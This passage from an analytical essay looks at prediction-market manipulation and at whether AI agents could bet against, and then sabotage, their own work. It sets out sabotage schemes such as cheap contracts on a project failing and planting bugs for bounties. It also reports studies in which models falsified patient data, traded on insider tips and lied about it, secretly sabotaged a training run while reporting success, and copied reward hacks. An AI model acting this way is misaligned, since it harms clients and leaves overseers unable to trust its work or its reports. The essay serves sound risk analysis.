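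To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, the researchers picked the 10% with the largest final burst relative to normal trading in the same round. The net flow in these bursts was at least 16 times the round's typical level. When a burst went against a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal rounds.

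That gap alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a big burst of selling lowers the price whether the seller wants to win a bet or has just seen bad news. The gap could also come from hedging by market makers, who might buy or sell Bitcoin to protect themselves against contracts they had sold. But their exposure builds up over the whole round, so they have little reason to leave all the hedging to the last ten seconds. And when one side is almost certain to win, small changes in the price of Bitcoin hardly affect the contract's value, so there is very little to hedge.

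### Why a longer window helps

The pattern was much weaker in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts. Net flow in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Over 15 minutes, Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price, so a push of the same size is less likely to move it back across that price.

Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which orders to buy or sell Bitcoin arrive one at a time. Last-minute orders can change the result only if the earlier buying and selling roughly cancelled out. If a coin toss decided whether each order was to buy or sell, the chance of an exact balance would be 50% after two orders, 25% after ten and 8% after a hundred. Traders who know what Bitcoin is worth make a balance even less likely, because they all trade in the same direction.

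The 15-minute figures come from before the launch of the five-minute contract, so manipulators may not have discovered the method yet. A change in Polymarket's rules provides a better test. From August 14, 2026, the five-minute contract used the average price over 60 seconds instead of a single reading. A push in the last ten seconds moves this average a sixth as much as a single reading. To have the same effect as before, a manipulator would have to push the price about six times as far or keep it up for the whole minute.

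The table gives the share of rounds won by the underdog, the side less likely to win according to market prices. It covers the last 79 days under single readings and the first 79 days under the 60-second average.

| Favourite's chance, according to the market | Single reading, push for the underdog | Single reading, normal rounds | 60-second average, push for the underdog | 60-second average, normal rounds |
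|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 59% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 49% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

When the outcome depended on a single reading, a late push made the underdog much more likely to win, however confident the market was. When it depended on an average, a late push made almost no difference or was associated with a lower win rate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the market's confidence ten seconds before the end in the earlier period and 60 seconds before in the later one. They found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the full minute.

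The profits almost disappeared as well. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts identified by the researchers made $7.4 million in rounds with large bursts. In the 79 days after it, they made only $8,000 in such rounds. Part of this drop may be due to chance, since the researchers had again picked the accounts by their profits. Publicity may also have contributed, because Bloomberg reported the study in July and only 323 of the accounts kept trading. But those 323 were at least as active as before, trading in about 1,850 rounds each, and they no longer did better in rounds with a burst than in other rounds. The win rates in the table are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on picking accounts that had already won.

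### Only knowing the result

In autumn 2026 the organiser of the Ballon d'Or, an award for the world's best footballer, filed a complaint about bets on the winners. Halvorsen (2026), in *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*, reports that 12 accounts made about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five. Journalists from many countries vote on the award, so one corrupt voter could hardly have fixed all five places, but someone who saw the results early could easily have made these bets.

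Employees can bet on their own organisation's decisions in the same way. By February 2026, OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't say publicly that the employee had changed a product or a launch date to win a bet.

Knowledge and influence often go together in a job like that. Someone who knows a product will launch on Thursday may also be able to delay it until Friday, and trading records alone wouldn't show whether the employee had relied on knowledge or influence.

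It can be hard to prove even that a bettor knew something early. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) looked at the trader's wider betting history and found that it suggested other explanations.

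### How often does it happen?

The known cases are a poor guide to how often people change outcomes, because the ones that are discovered are probably the clumsiest. A five-degree jump at dusk is hard to miss, especially when it happens twice, but the man who runs one of the French weather forums told MyToken that he and others first blamed the April 6 jump on a sensor problem. Someone who added one degree on a warm afternoon might have won without anyone noticing.

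News coverage can also make manipulation look more common than it is. Reporters look for improbable wins, and among hundreds of thousands of traders, some will win improbable bets by luck.

The Bitcoin data cover every round, not only the suspicious ones, so they allow a rough estimate of how often people try to change an event they have bet on. Large final bursts occurred in 10.3% of rounds in the 79 days before the move to an average price and in 6.2% in the 79 days after it, when pushing the price was no longer profitable. If nothing else changed, someone made a burst to win a bet in about 4% of the earlier rounds, or 12 a day. Trading conditions surely did change somewhat, so this figure is approximate. The contract was also unusually easy to manipulate, and the rate for athletes or office workers could be very different.

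Apart from the attack in Dortmund, these cases involved outcomes that one person could change quickly and easily, such as a pitch, a few minutes of basketball, or one reading of a thermometer or a price. Most individual winnings were also modest. The 821 Bitcoin accounts made an average of about $10,000 each over two months, and the two Paris bets brought in about $35,000 between them. These sums are far too small to bribe a whole football team, but they may be enough to tempt someone who can change the result alone in a few minutes.

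## Can AI agents hold positions against the work they do?

AI agents can already trade options, crypto derivatives and event contracts through their owners' accounts, and the same agents can write software for paying clients. But almost nobody runs a market on the outcomes of ordinary jobs. For now, agents can bet against their own work mostly when the client is a listed company or a crypto project, or when the work affects one of the few business events that prediction markets cover. There don't seem to be any documented cases of an agent spoiling a client's work to win a bet.

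### What agents can do now

In May the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account, and launched a credit card that agents can use. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened these accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. The tools include data look-ups, so not every use is a trade. Agents could trade only shares at first. They can now also trade options and crypto, but not futures or event contracts, according to the comparison site Finder.

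Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes instructions for connecting Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which programmers use to write software. One agent could therefore have access to both a client's code and an account that can buy put options on the client's shares.

Agents can also trade in other markets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase launched accounts in which agents can trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives within limits the user sets. Since September, agents on the investing app Public have been able to trade Kalshi's event contracts. The agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve, and can't trade outside them (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). pmxt, an open-source program, connects agents such as Claude and Cursor to Polymarket, and to Kalshi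 if users host the software themselves.

Agents also pay for things, but the amounts are small. The best-known system for payments between programs is x402, which lets an agent pay for data or computing power as it requests them. After removing test payments and artificial trading, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts about $15.0 million in 109.6 million x402 transactions between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, an average of 14 cents per payment. The total is less than a thousandth of what people traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026 alone.

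Agents hiring other agents is even less common, at least between companies. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that companies used many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent often starts several others and gives each a part of the task. The same company usually controls all of these agents, so it has no obvious reason to bet against them.

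### Control without a vote

Hedged shareholders get control from their votes and insured lenders get it from their right to refuse a deal, while an agent gets control from its task. An agent that executes a task can do it badly. An agent that reviews other agents' work can pass a serious fault or reject good work, and one rejection may stop a project just as one large lender's refusal can stop a rescue. An agent that routes tasks can send a difficult job to an agent that will probably fail. The routing agent, like a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, has influence only as long as others follow its choices.

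As with the human contractor, the agent's fee takes the place of the share, and the hedge is any asset that gains value if the task fails. But a shareholder with 2% of a company bears 2% of any damage, however large, while an agent usually loses only its fee. If the client pays in advance or per request, the agent doesn't lose even that, so any position against the task makes its net exposure negative.

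Clients could pay agents only for good results, as economists often recommend when an employer can't observe effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to AI, using the example of a miner whose hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for finding gold is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

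This example doesn't include outside bets, but even one contract that pays $1 when there is no gold would make hard work unprofitable, as with the partial hedges described earlier. Rauba and colleagues focus mainly on goals that a model picks up in training, such as avoiding replacement, but a financial position can create the same conflict without any flaw in the model.

### Betting on a missed deadline or target

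The simplest way for an agent to hold a position against its work is to trade an event contract on its own task. Agents can trade event contracts today, but a contract on whether one company's new website will be ready by Friday is still mostly hypothetical, and few people would want to trade it. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the growth in volume to sports, where an agent that builds websites has no control over the outcomes.

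Contracts on company results are closer to agents' work. Grigera Naón mentions quarterly shipments as something that Public's users might want to track, and Robinhood has announced "earnings contracts" on key company metrics. Suppose a contract pays if a car maker ships fewer than 100,000 cars this quarter, and the company is on course to ship 100,002. An agent that schedules deliveries could decide the result by delaying three cars. In most quarters the total wouldn't be that close, and the agent would have almost no control over the result. Similarly, a brief push on the price of Bitcoin decided Polymarket's contracts only in close rounds.

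### Betting against the client's shares or tokens

An agent with a Robinhood account can already buy puts on a client's shares, if its owner allows it. But damage to one project hardly affects a large company's share price. Duronio, the PaineWebber employee, failed for the same reason. If a company is worth $50 billion, a failed $50,000 project costs it a millionth of its value.

Agents that write public announcements could influence the price more, because other agents may react to what they publish. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three language models a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. The models also sold after reading a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The man who wrote that release had sold Emulex shares short.

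Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with agents that traded as these models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, since each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived at about the same time. Either strict loss limits enforced outside the models or an automatic freeze on orders prevented the crash. But the results suggest an agent writing a client's press releases could have much more control over the share price than one writing the client's software.

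A small crypto project is an easier target. Its software may hold most of its users' money, so one deliberate flaw could make its token nearly worthless. An agent that writes or reviews the code would have a lot of control over the token's price. Agents on Coinbase can trade crypto derivatives, but exchanges mostly offer derivatives on large, well-known tokens, so it may be hard to bet against the small projects that a single agent could ruin.

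### Buying cover on the project

An agent might also insure its fee. If the insurer never pays more than the agent lost, the agent doesn't gain by failing.

If the agent can buy the same cover several times, it could gain more from failure than from success. Suppose five automated sellers each insure the $20 fee without knowing about the others. Leaving aside the premiums, the agent receives $20 if it succeeds and $100 if it fails, so its net exposure is minus $80. An ordinary insurer would ask about other policies and want proof of the loss. A seller that deals with anonymous agents might struggle to do either. This kind of cover for agents' work is hypothetical for now.

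### Finding faults for money

Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws in their software. Suppose an agent earns $100 for writing a payment system, and the company offers $500 for each serious flaw. The agent could plant a flaw and have a second account report it. Together the two accounts would collect $600, or $500 if the company refused to pay the original fee.

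An owner could use existing bug bounties to profit from sabotage by having one agent plant flaws in a company's code and another report them. This needs no new market and no trader willing to bet on the code's success, because the company has already promised to pay for flaws. Companies often exclude the people who wrote the code, but that rule works only if they can tell that the writer and the finder have the same owner. A finder that reported flaws only in one writer's code would look suspicious after a while. The scheme could also do more damage than the owner intended, since someone else might find a flaw first and exploit it.

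A similar problem can arise without a bounty. An agent that reviews work might reject sound work and recommend a repair service that belongs to the agent's owner. The client would then pay for repairs it didn't need.

### Five agents and a $50,000 project

Suppose a client hires five agents to research, design, write, test and install a new ordering system. The system is worth $50,000 to the client if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Each agent earns $20 if the system works, and any one of them can make it fail.

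Each agent's fee is 0.04% of the project's value, or $20 on a $50,000 project. If an agent holds 21 contracts that each pay $1 if the project fails, it ends up $1 better off when the project fails than when it succeeds, while the client loses $50,000. Those contracts cost $1.05 at 5 cents each. A $21 bribe from a rival company would have a similar effect.

The agent might still not sabotage its work for $1. Suppose honest work leaves a 5% chance of failure, sabotage makes failure certain, and the expected penalty for sabotage is $10. Under the condition derived earlier, sabotage pays once the agent holds 31 contracts, which cost $1.55 in total.

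Checking the work offers limited protection. If another agent catches and repairs 80% of deliberate faults, sabotage raises the chance of failure from 5% to only 24%. The threshold rises to 73 contracts, but these still cost only $3.65 in total.

The hedge fund Perry spent millions on votes in Mylan that couldn't guarantee the result it wanted. In this example, by contrast, the client pays the agent to take control, and each agent can stop the project alone. But finding someone willing to sell the contracts is much harder, since hardly anyone would want to bet on a single company's ordering system.

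The client could raise the fees, but it would have to raise all five. To outweigh a possible position of 1,000 contracts, each fee would have to be more than $1,000 and payable only on success. That would cost the client over $5,000 instead of $100, and an agent with 2,000 contracts would still earn more if the project failed.

Longer chains of agents are riskier. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of holding a position that reverses its interest, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with five agents and 64% with fifty. Not every such agent could spoil a real project, though, because some work is easy to replace and some has backups.

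Fees can also be far smaller than $20. If an agent sells a piece of data for 14 cents, the average x402 payment, a single $1 contract pays about seven times the agent's fee. Most of these purchases probably don't matter much, but the buyer may use some of the data to make an expensive decision, so a false answer could do much more harm than the price of the data suggests.

### Whose position is it?

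The agent itself, the owner who runs it, or the developer who built the underlying model could hold a position against the task.

Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for every trade their agent makes, so in that sense the positions belong to the customer. On a blockchain, an agent that has the password-like key to a wallet can spend the money in it without a bank or broker. But that money gives the agent an incentive only if the agent pursues money. If an owner told an agent to earn as much as possible and gave it both a client's task and a trading account, the agent would have the same financial incentives as the human contractor in the earlier examples.

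Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agent has such a goal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare designing a training reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Developers can't specify everything they want in the reward, so even they can't be sure what an agent is trying to achieve. Whether current models respond to a financial reason to fail is a separate, experimental question.

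An agent's owner can bet against a task and sabotage it without the agent knowing. Suppose an agent has promised to move a client's records to a new database by Friday. Its owner buys contracts that pay if the work is late, then cuts the agent's computing budget so that it runs out on Thursday. The agent works honestly until then, so its logs contain no sign of sabotage, and tests of the model's honesty wouldn't have predicted the failure.

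The people betting on basketball player Jontay Porter's statistics needed his cooperation. An AI agent's owner can make the agent perform worse without its cooperation by switching it to a weaker model, giving it poor information, or putting another client's work first.

Owners can also hide a motive inside an ordinary instruction. Hadfield and Koh note that people may be able to choose an AI negotiator's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. For example, a lender insured through credit default swaps could tell its agent to accept nothing less than full repayment. Without knowing about the swaps, the agent would turn down a rescue that an uninsured lender would accept.

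In other cases an agent may know more than its owner intended. An agent connected to Robinhood can trade only in its dedicated account, but it can read the positions in all of its owner's Robinhood accounts. If the agent also works for a client, it could discover that its owner has bought puts on that client's shares. It could then see that its owner would profit from failure, even if the owner never asked for bad work.

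Reid and colleagues cover many ways agents from different organisations can fail together, including through conflicting incentives. But they explicitly exclude failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. That exclusion may cover an owner who secretly bets against a client's task.

**The developer.** A developer can change the behaviour of every agent that uses its model. If it held positions against those agents' clients, one update could affect thousands of tasks at once. This is hypothetical, and a large developer would risk losing its customers for a fairly small gain. An employee who can alter a model's instructions, or slow its service on a particular day, has less to lose than the company and might hold a few thousand dollars of contracts on an event that the change would affect.

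The three parties' interests can also conflict. The agent might pursue only its $20 fee while its owner, who can switch it off, would gain $5,000 if the work failed. Adding up the agent's own assets would give a positive net exposure but leave out the owner's interest in failure.

### What is different from human markets?

An agent can use one identity for work and another for betting much more easily than a person can. Robinhood knows who its customers are and limits each to ten individual investing accounts, but anyone can open thousands of wallets on a public blockchain without giving a name. A client could check every trade made from the wallet it pays and still miss a bet the agent placed from another.

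Some developers are trying to make agents easier to identify. ERC-8004, a standard for blockchain registries, lets agents register an identity and collect feedback from customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two studies that found many registrations were placeholders or showed little real activity. The standard also includes a registry where independent parties can vouch for an agent's performance, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports no confirmed use of it on the main networks during the period it covers.

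The number of registered agents is therefore a poor guide to how many are working. On August 3, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 20,922 identities that advertised services through a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A search for the wallets behind a sample of these identities found 445 active wallets. Even from a genuine identity, a client can learn only about the agent's past work, not what its owner holds elsewhere.

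Someone who runs ten copies of one agent doesn't need to recruit accomplices, who, as Hanson pointed out, might give a plot away. The copies could also coordinate without exchanging messages, since each can predict roughly what the others will do. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate where ordinary players would betray each other.

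The calculation for the five-agent project is also misleading if the agents are copies, because it assumed that their interests were independent. If all five are copies with the same owner, either all of them have a reason to spoil the project or none does. The chance that any agent has such a reason falls from 9.6% to 2%, but if one does, so does the agent that tests the system. A client who wants an independent check needs a tester with a different owner, and preferably a different model. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about accidents, noting that a flaw in one agent's design appears in every copy, while human employees tend to make different mistakes.

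Speed mostly helps an agent buy its position. It can accept a task, bet against it and ruin the work before anyone reads the first progress report. But it may still have to wait weeks for the contract to pay, which gives the client time to investigate. The danger is greater when everything settles at once, as in the Beanstalk attack, where borrowed votes took effect immediately. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that people often won't be able to oversee agents in real time because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

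Tomašev and colleagues mainly worry about a crash among trading agents that spreads to the rest of the economy, not about agents betting against their own work. They suggest that agents could use a separate currency, which would partly insulate the two economies from each other. This might stop an agent from spending its earnings on a bet in an ordinary market, but its owner could still place the same bet with dollars.

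The law may also deter agents less than it deters people. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an agent by dismissing it or suing it. Visa says that if an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't obvious whether the owner, the platform, the model's developer or the seller should be responsible. When agents hire other agents, the client may not know who owns the one that failed. These problems lower the expected penalty for sabotage, and so reduce the number of contracts an agent must hold for sabotage to be profitable.

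Courts can punish an agent's owner if they can find them. An owner who bets against a client through a Robinhood account in their own name therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who uses an anonymous wallet. Software can also be easier to investigate than a person. If the client has complete records of an agent's instructions and actions, it can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and see how often it fails. A human contractor can blame a failure on a bad day, but if an agent failed once and then succeeds in all hundred reruns, the failure would need another explanation, such as a change its owner made.

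## Would AI agents act on an incentive to fail?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model a financial stake in failing its own task, so it is an open question whether AI agents would sabotage work to win a bet. The existing evidence is indirect. Promising a model a reward seems to have little effect on the quality of its work. Telling it to maximise profit has more effect, although some models hardly respond. An agent that serves an owner who has bet on failure is probably a bigger danger than an agent that wants the money for itself.

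### The nearest experiments

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) has the closest design. Researchers gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, a scenario about Alpha, a fictional character with a portfolio. They told the models that Alpha's gains and losses weren't theirs and that their own scores were separate. In one version, hiding information protected Alpha's gains but lowered the model's score.

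The model's score shifted preferences about what to report by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's financial gains. But this part of the study was exploratory, and the two stakes weren't comparable in size. Neither stake rewarded the model for failing at a task.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes another experiment, on a platform where agents build forecasting models, submit them and stake on them. The payout is the stake multiplied by the forecasting model's score, so an agent always earns more by doing better.

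Researchers could run the missing experiment on a similar platform. They would give some agents a bet that pays when their forecasts score badly, others a bet that pays when their forecasts score well, and a third group no bet. If the first group submitted worse forecasts than the other two, the bet would be the likely cause. Researchers could also vary the size of the bet to see whether the work gets worse only once net exposure turns negative. Finally, they could compare agents that hold the bet themselves with agents whose owner holds it.

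### Does a model care about money?

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of motivating people will work on AI agents. A bonus, for example, appeals to self-interest, which Kolt considers "arguably absent" in an AI agent. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers choose. If so, a bet on failure wouldn't tempt an agent either.

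Developers could make an agent care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create a conflict of interest whenever the agent worked for someone else. An agent that works harder to earn a $100 bonus might also do worse work to win a $200 bet on its own failure.

The best evidence for Kolt's side is *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking, which predicted its answers to new questions 94% of the time.

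The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won, and the model had ranked that outcome highly in some cases but not in others. AI judges that couldn't see the promise preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but promising an outcome they had ranked highly didn't get them to do it.

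The consequences of winning did matter when winning would fund something harmful. In that case, judges preferred the model's entry over one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So a model may do worse work because it objects to what success would cause.

These results make it less likely that a line in a prompt about winning a bet would lead a model to fail on purpose. But Zhou and Ackerman offered rewards only for good work, and failing on purpose is often easier than improving. The rewards also gave the models nothing they could use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that developers should reward agents with "resources, not adjectives", such as a larger computing budget or permission to do more. A trading account that pays for an agent's computing would be such a resource, though it would matter only to an agent that had a use for the extra computing.

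Models also tend to be generous with money in games. In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say. People keep more than two thirds on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that most models gave away far more than a self-interested player would, and became more generous as the sum grew. Qwen was more often selfish. Small changes to the instructions changed how some models split the money, so generosity in a game may not last once an owner asks for profit.

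### An instruction can replace self-interest

An agent doesn't have to want money to act on a bet, because an owner's instruction to earn as much as possible can give it the same incentive. Training could also create this incentive. If a developer rewarded an agent for its combined earnings from jobs and trades, training would favour sabotage whenever it raised the total, even if the developer had never considered that sabotage might pay off.

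*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 as a seller of expert services, like a mechanic whose customers can't tell whether they need a cheap repair or an expensive one. In theory, such a seller can win trust by earning the same margin on both repairs, since it then gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. In the market where theory predicted equal margins, GPT-5.1 set them only when it was instructed to be self-interested. A profit-seeking agent may have good reason to remove a conflict of interest that customers can see, but that reason disappears if the conflict comes from a hidden bet.

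Ordinary business language can also affect how models judge risks. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document paired an ambiguous warning, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with a reassuring comment from a company expert. Each model reviewed the documents with and without an extra paragraph telling it to maximise profitability without raising false alarms or missing serious risks.

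With that paragraph, models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often, and the share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise growth or efficiency had similar effects, but an instruction to focus on safety had almost none. The effect ranged from over 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini to close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen. The models were mostly from 2025. When the danger was obvious, every model reported it.

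An agent that reviews a client's software would face similar close calls. If its owner had bet on failure and told it to maximise profit, it might let a few more doubtful faults through, and the client would struggle to notice such a small shift. But the models in So's experiment worked for the company whose profit they were supposed to increase. They didn't have to work out that an owner's bet made failure profitable, or choose between that owner and a client.

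Targets can also lead agents to break explicit rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the lab results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify. Across all scenarios, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

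Half of the prompts ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other half only made clear that the target mattered. The difference had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which committed violations in 42.5% and 45% of runs. But the agents were cheating to make their work look successful. If the target had been the balance of a trading account that held a bet on the task failing, the same tendency might have led them to spoil the work, but the benchmark has no such scenario.

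Losing money seems to affect agents even when the money isn't theirs. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026), agents ran simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents used, and they often chose harmful ways out.

Models may also respond more to incentives when they think for longer. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which some models hired others and chose their contracts. The employers preferred enforceable incentives over trust, and the models behaved more as economic theory predicts when they deliberated more. If the same is true of bets, a better reasoner with a profit goal would be more likely to notice that it could profit from failure.

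### Breaking the law for an employer's profit

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether agents would make an illegal trade. The agents managed a simulated firm's portfolio. They had a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about a coming merger. Nobody told them to trade on the tip, or to hide it if they did. They then had to explain their decision in a report and respond when a manager asked directly whether they had known about the merger.

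Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Teams of three did so in 68.2% of runs, with one agent gathering information, another recommending a strategy and the third deciding.

The researchers compared ethical, neutral, profit-maximising and ruthless instructions. Illegal trades generally became more common as the instructions became more permissive. With ruthless instructions, single agents traded illegally and kept lying about it in 60% of runs, and teams did so in 83%. But even with ethical instructions, teams under the most severe pressure, which the researchers call existential, traded illegally and kept lying in 80% of runs, a rate 71 percentage points higher than for single agents.

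These agents broke the law for profits that went to their employer, so an agent can do serious wrong without gaining anything itself. But they used information about a merger that was going to happen anyway. A saboteur has to ruin work that someone is relying on, and a model might be less willing to do that.

The seven models were also fairly weak open-weight ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best models. Extra training on honesty, which included no examples of insider trading, cut the share of team runs with persistent lying from 62% to 15%.

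### Sabotage for other reasons

Some models have spoiled work on purpose in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., Anthropic, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, with 20 runs each. The agent was responsible for a training run that would alter another model's capacity for introspection. The agent had already objected that this change would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent, but the team had overruled the objection.

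Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of these, it made the training run have no effect and reported it as a success, then admitted this when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes stopped or changed the experiment openly. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in 13 of 20 runs.

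To the team relying on the work, Gemini's sabotage looked much like what an agent that had bet on failure might do. But Gemini acted because it objected to the experiment, and money might not have had the same effect. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and developed this one largely by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. The results show that at least one widely used model can sabotage its work and hide the sabotage, but not how often this would happen in a real job.

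Another scenario from the same study is closer to the case of a dishonest owner. GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant to a founder who was closing his startup and had paid himself $35,000. The model sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, left the payment out of a reply to an investor's question, and removed it from a spreadsheet when the founder called it outdated. It refused to rewrite the board minutes. In other runs, it declined to send the figure or warned the investors even though the founder didn't want it to.

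GPT-5.5 had nothing to gain in any of these runs, so an owner with a bet might get an agent's help without offering it anything, but would risk the agent exposing the scheme. The founder was also the only person giving the agent orders. An agent working for a client would also have the client's instructions, and might put those first.

In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, a game run by the nonprofit project AI Digest, sabotage was part of an agent's role. Twelve agents built a computer game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the others, both on their second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Some models will evidently sabotage a project when the rules call for it, but they may treat a game very differently from a paying client's work.

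### Can one bad agent affect the others?

A saboteur could do more damage if other agents copied it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The agents solved programming problems that came with a faulty test. The test rejected correct code, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

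Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate cheat and the system accept the work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped more than rejection. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

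The agents in Vaid's experiments were trying to pass a test, not to make a project fail. But code that passes a test without working could serve an agent that has bet on the project's failure, especially if the bet settles after delivery. Agents with no such bet could then help the saboteur by copying its shortcuts.

Copying would weaken the protection that backups provide. In the earlier example of ten people looking for the same fault, one saboteur lowers the chance of finding it only from 95% to 93%. If five of the other nine copy the saboteur and stop looking properly, the chance drops to 70%. Vaid's results make such copying plausible for software, but all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Copying also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated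 on the next one.

An owner could also control many agents directly. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers. One dishonest agent ran up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When a seller's reputation fell too low, the agent replaced it with a new identity.

The buyers protected themselves fairly well. With three false sellers, the dishonest agent took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of revenue. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers became more suspicious, which presumably hurt honest sellers too.

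These numbers are less reassuring when an agent can bet on failure, because the dishonest seller needed many sales to make money, while a saboteur might need only one job if its bet is large enough. The experiment also did not test whether an agent would choose to deceive people for money, because the researchers assigned the seller its dishonest role.

Karten and colleagues also found that agents can ruin a business without meaning to. In another market, five firms competed on price for a simulated year. In a typical setting, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, mostly after cutting prices below cost. So did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports Kolt's point that AI agents often fail because they lack competence rather than because of a bad motive. A client who learns that a failed agent's owner had a bet would still have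 to rule out an honest mistake.

### How valuing profit restrains an agent

Many of these experiments involve agents that pursue a score or a goal their employer doesn't share. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks when market forces would hold such agents back. In this model, from an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, each firm gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for production or divert it to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing evaluations without doing the real work. It chooses the split that maximises

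*m × profit + proxy score*

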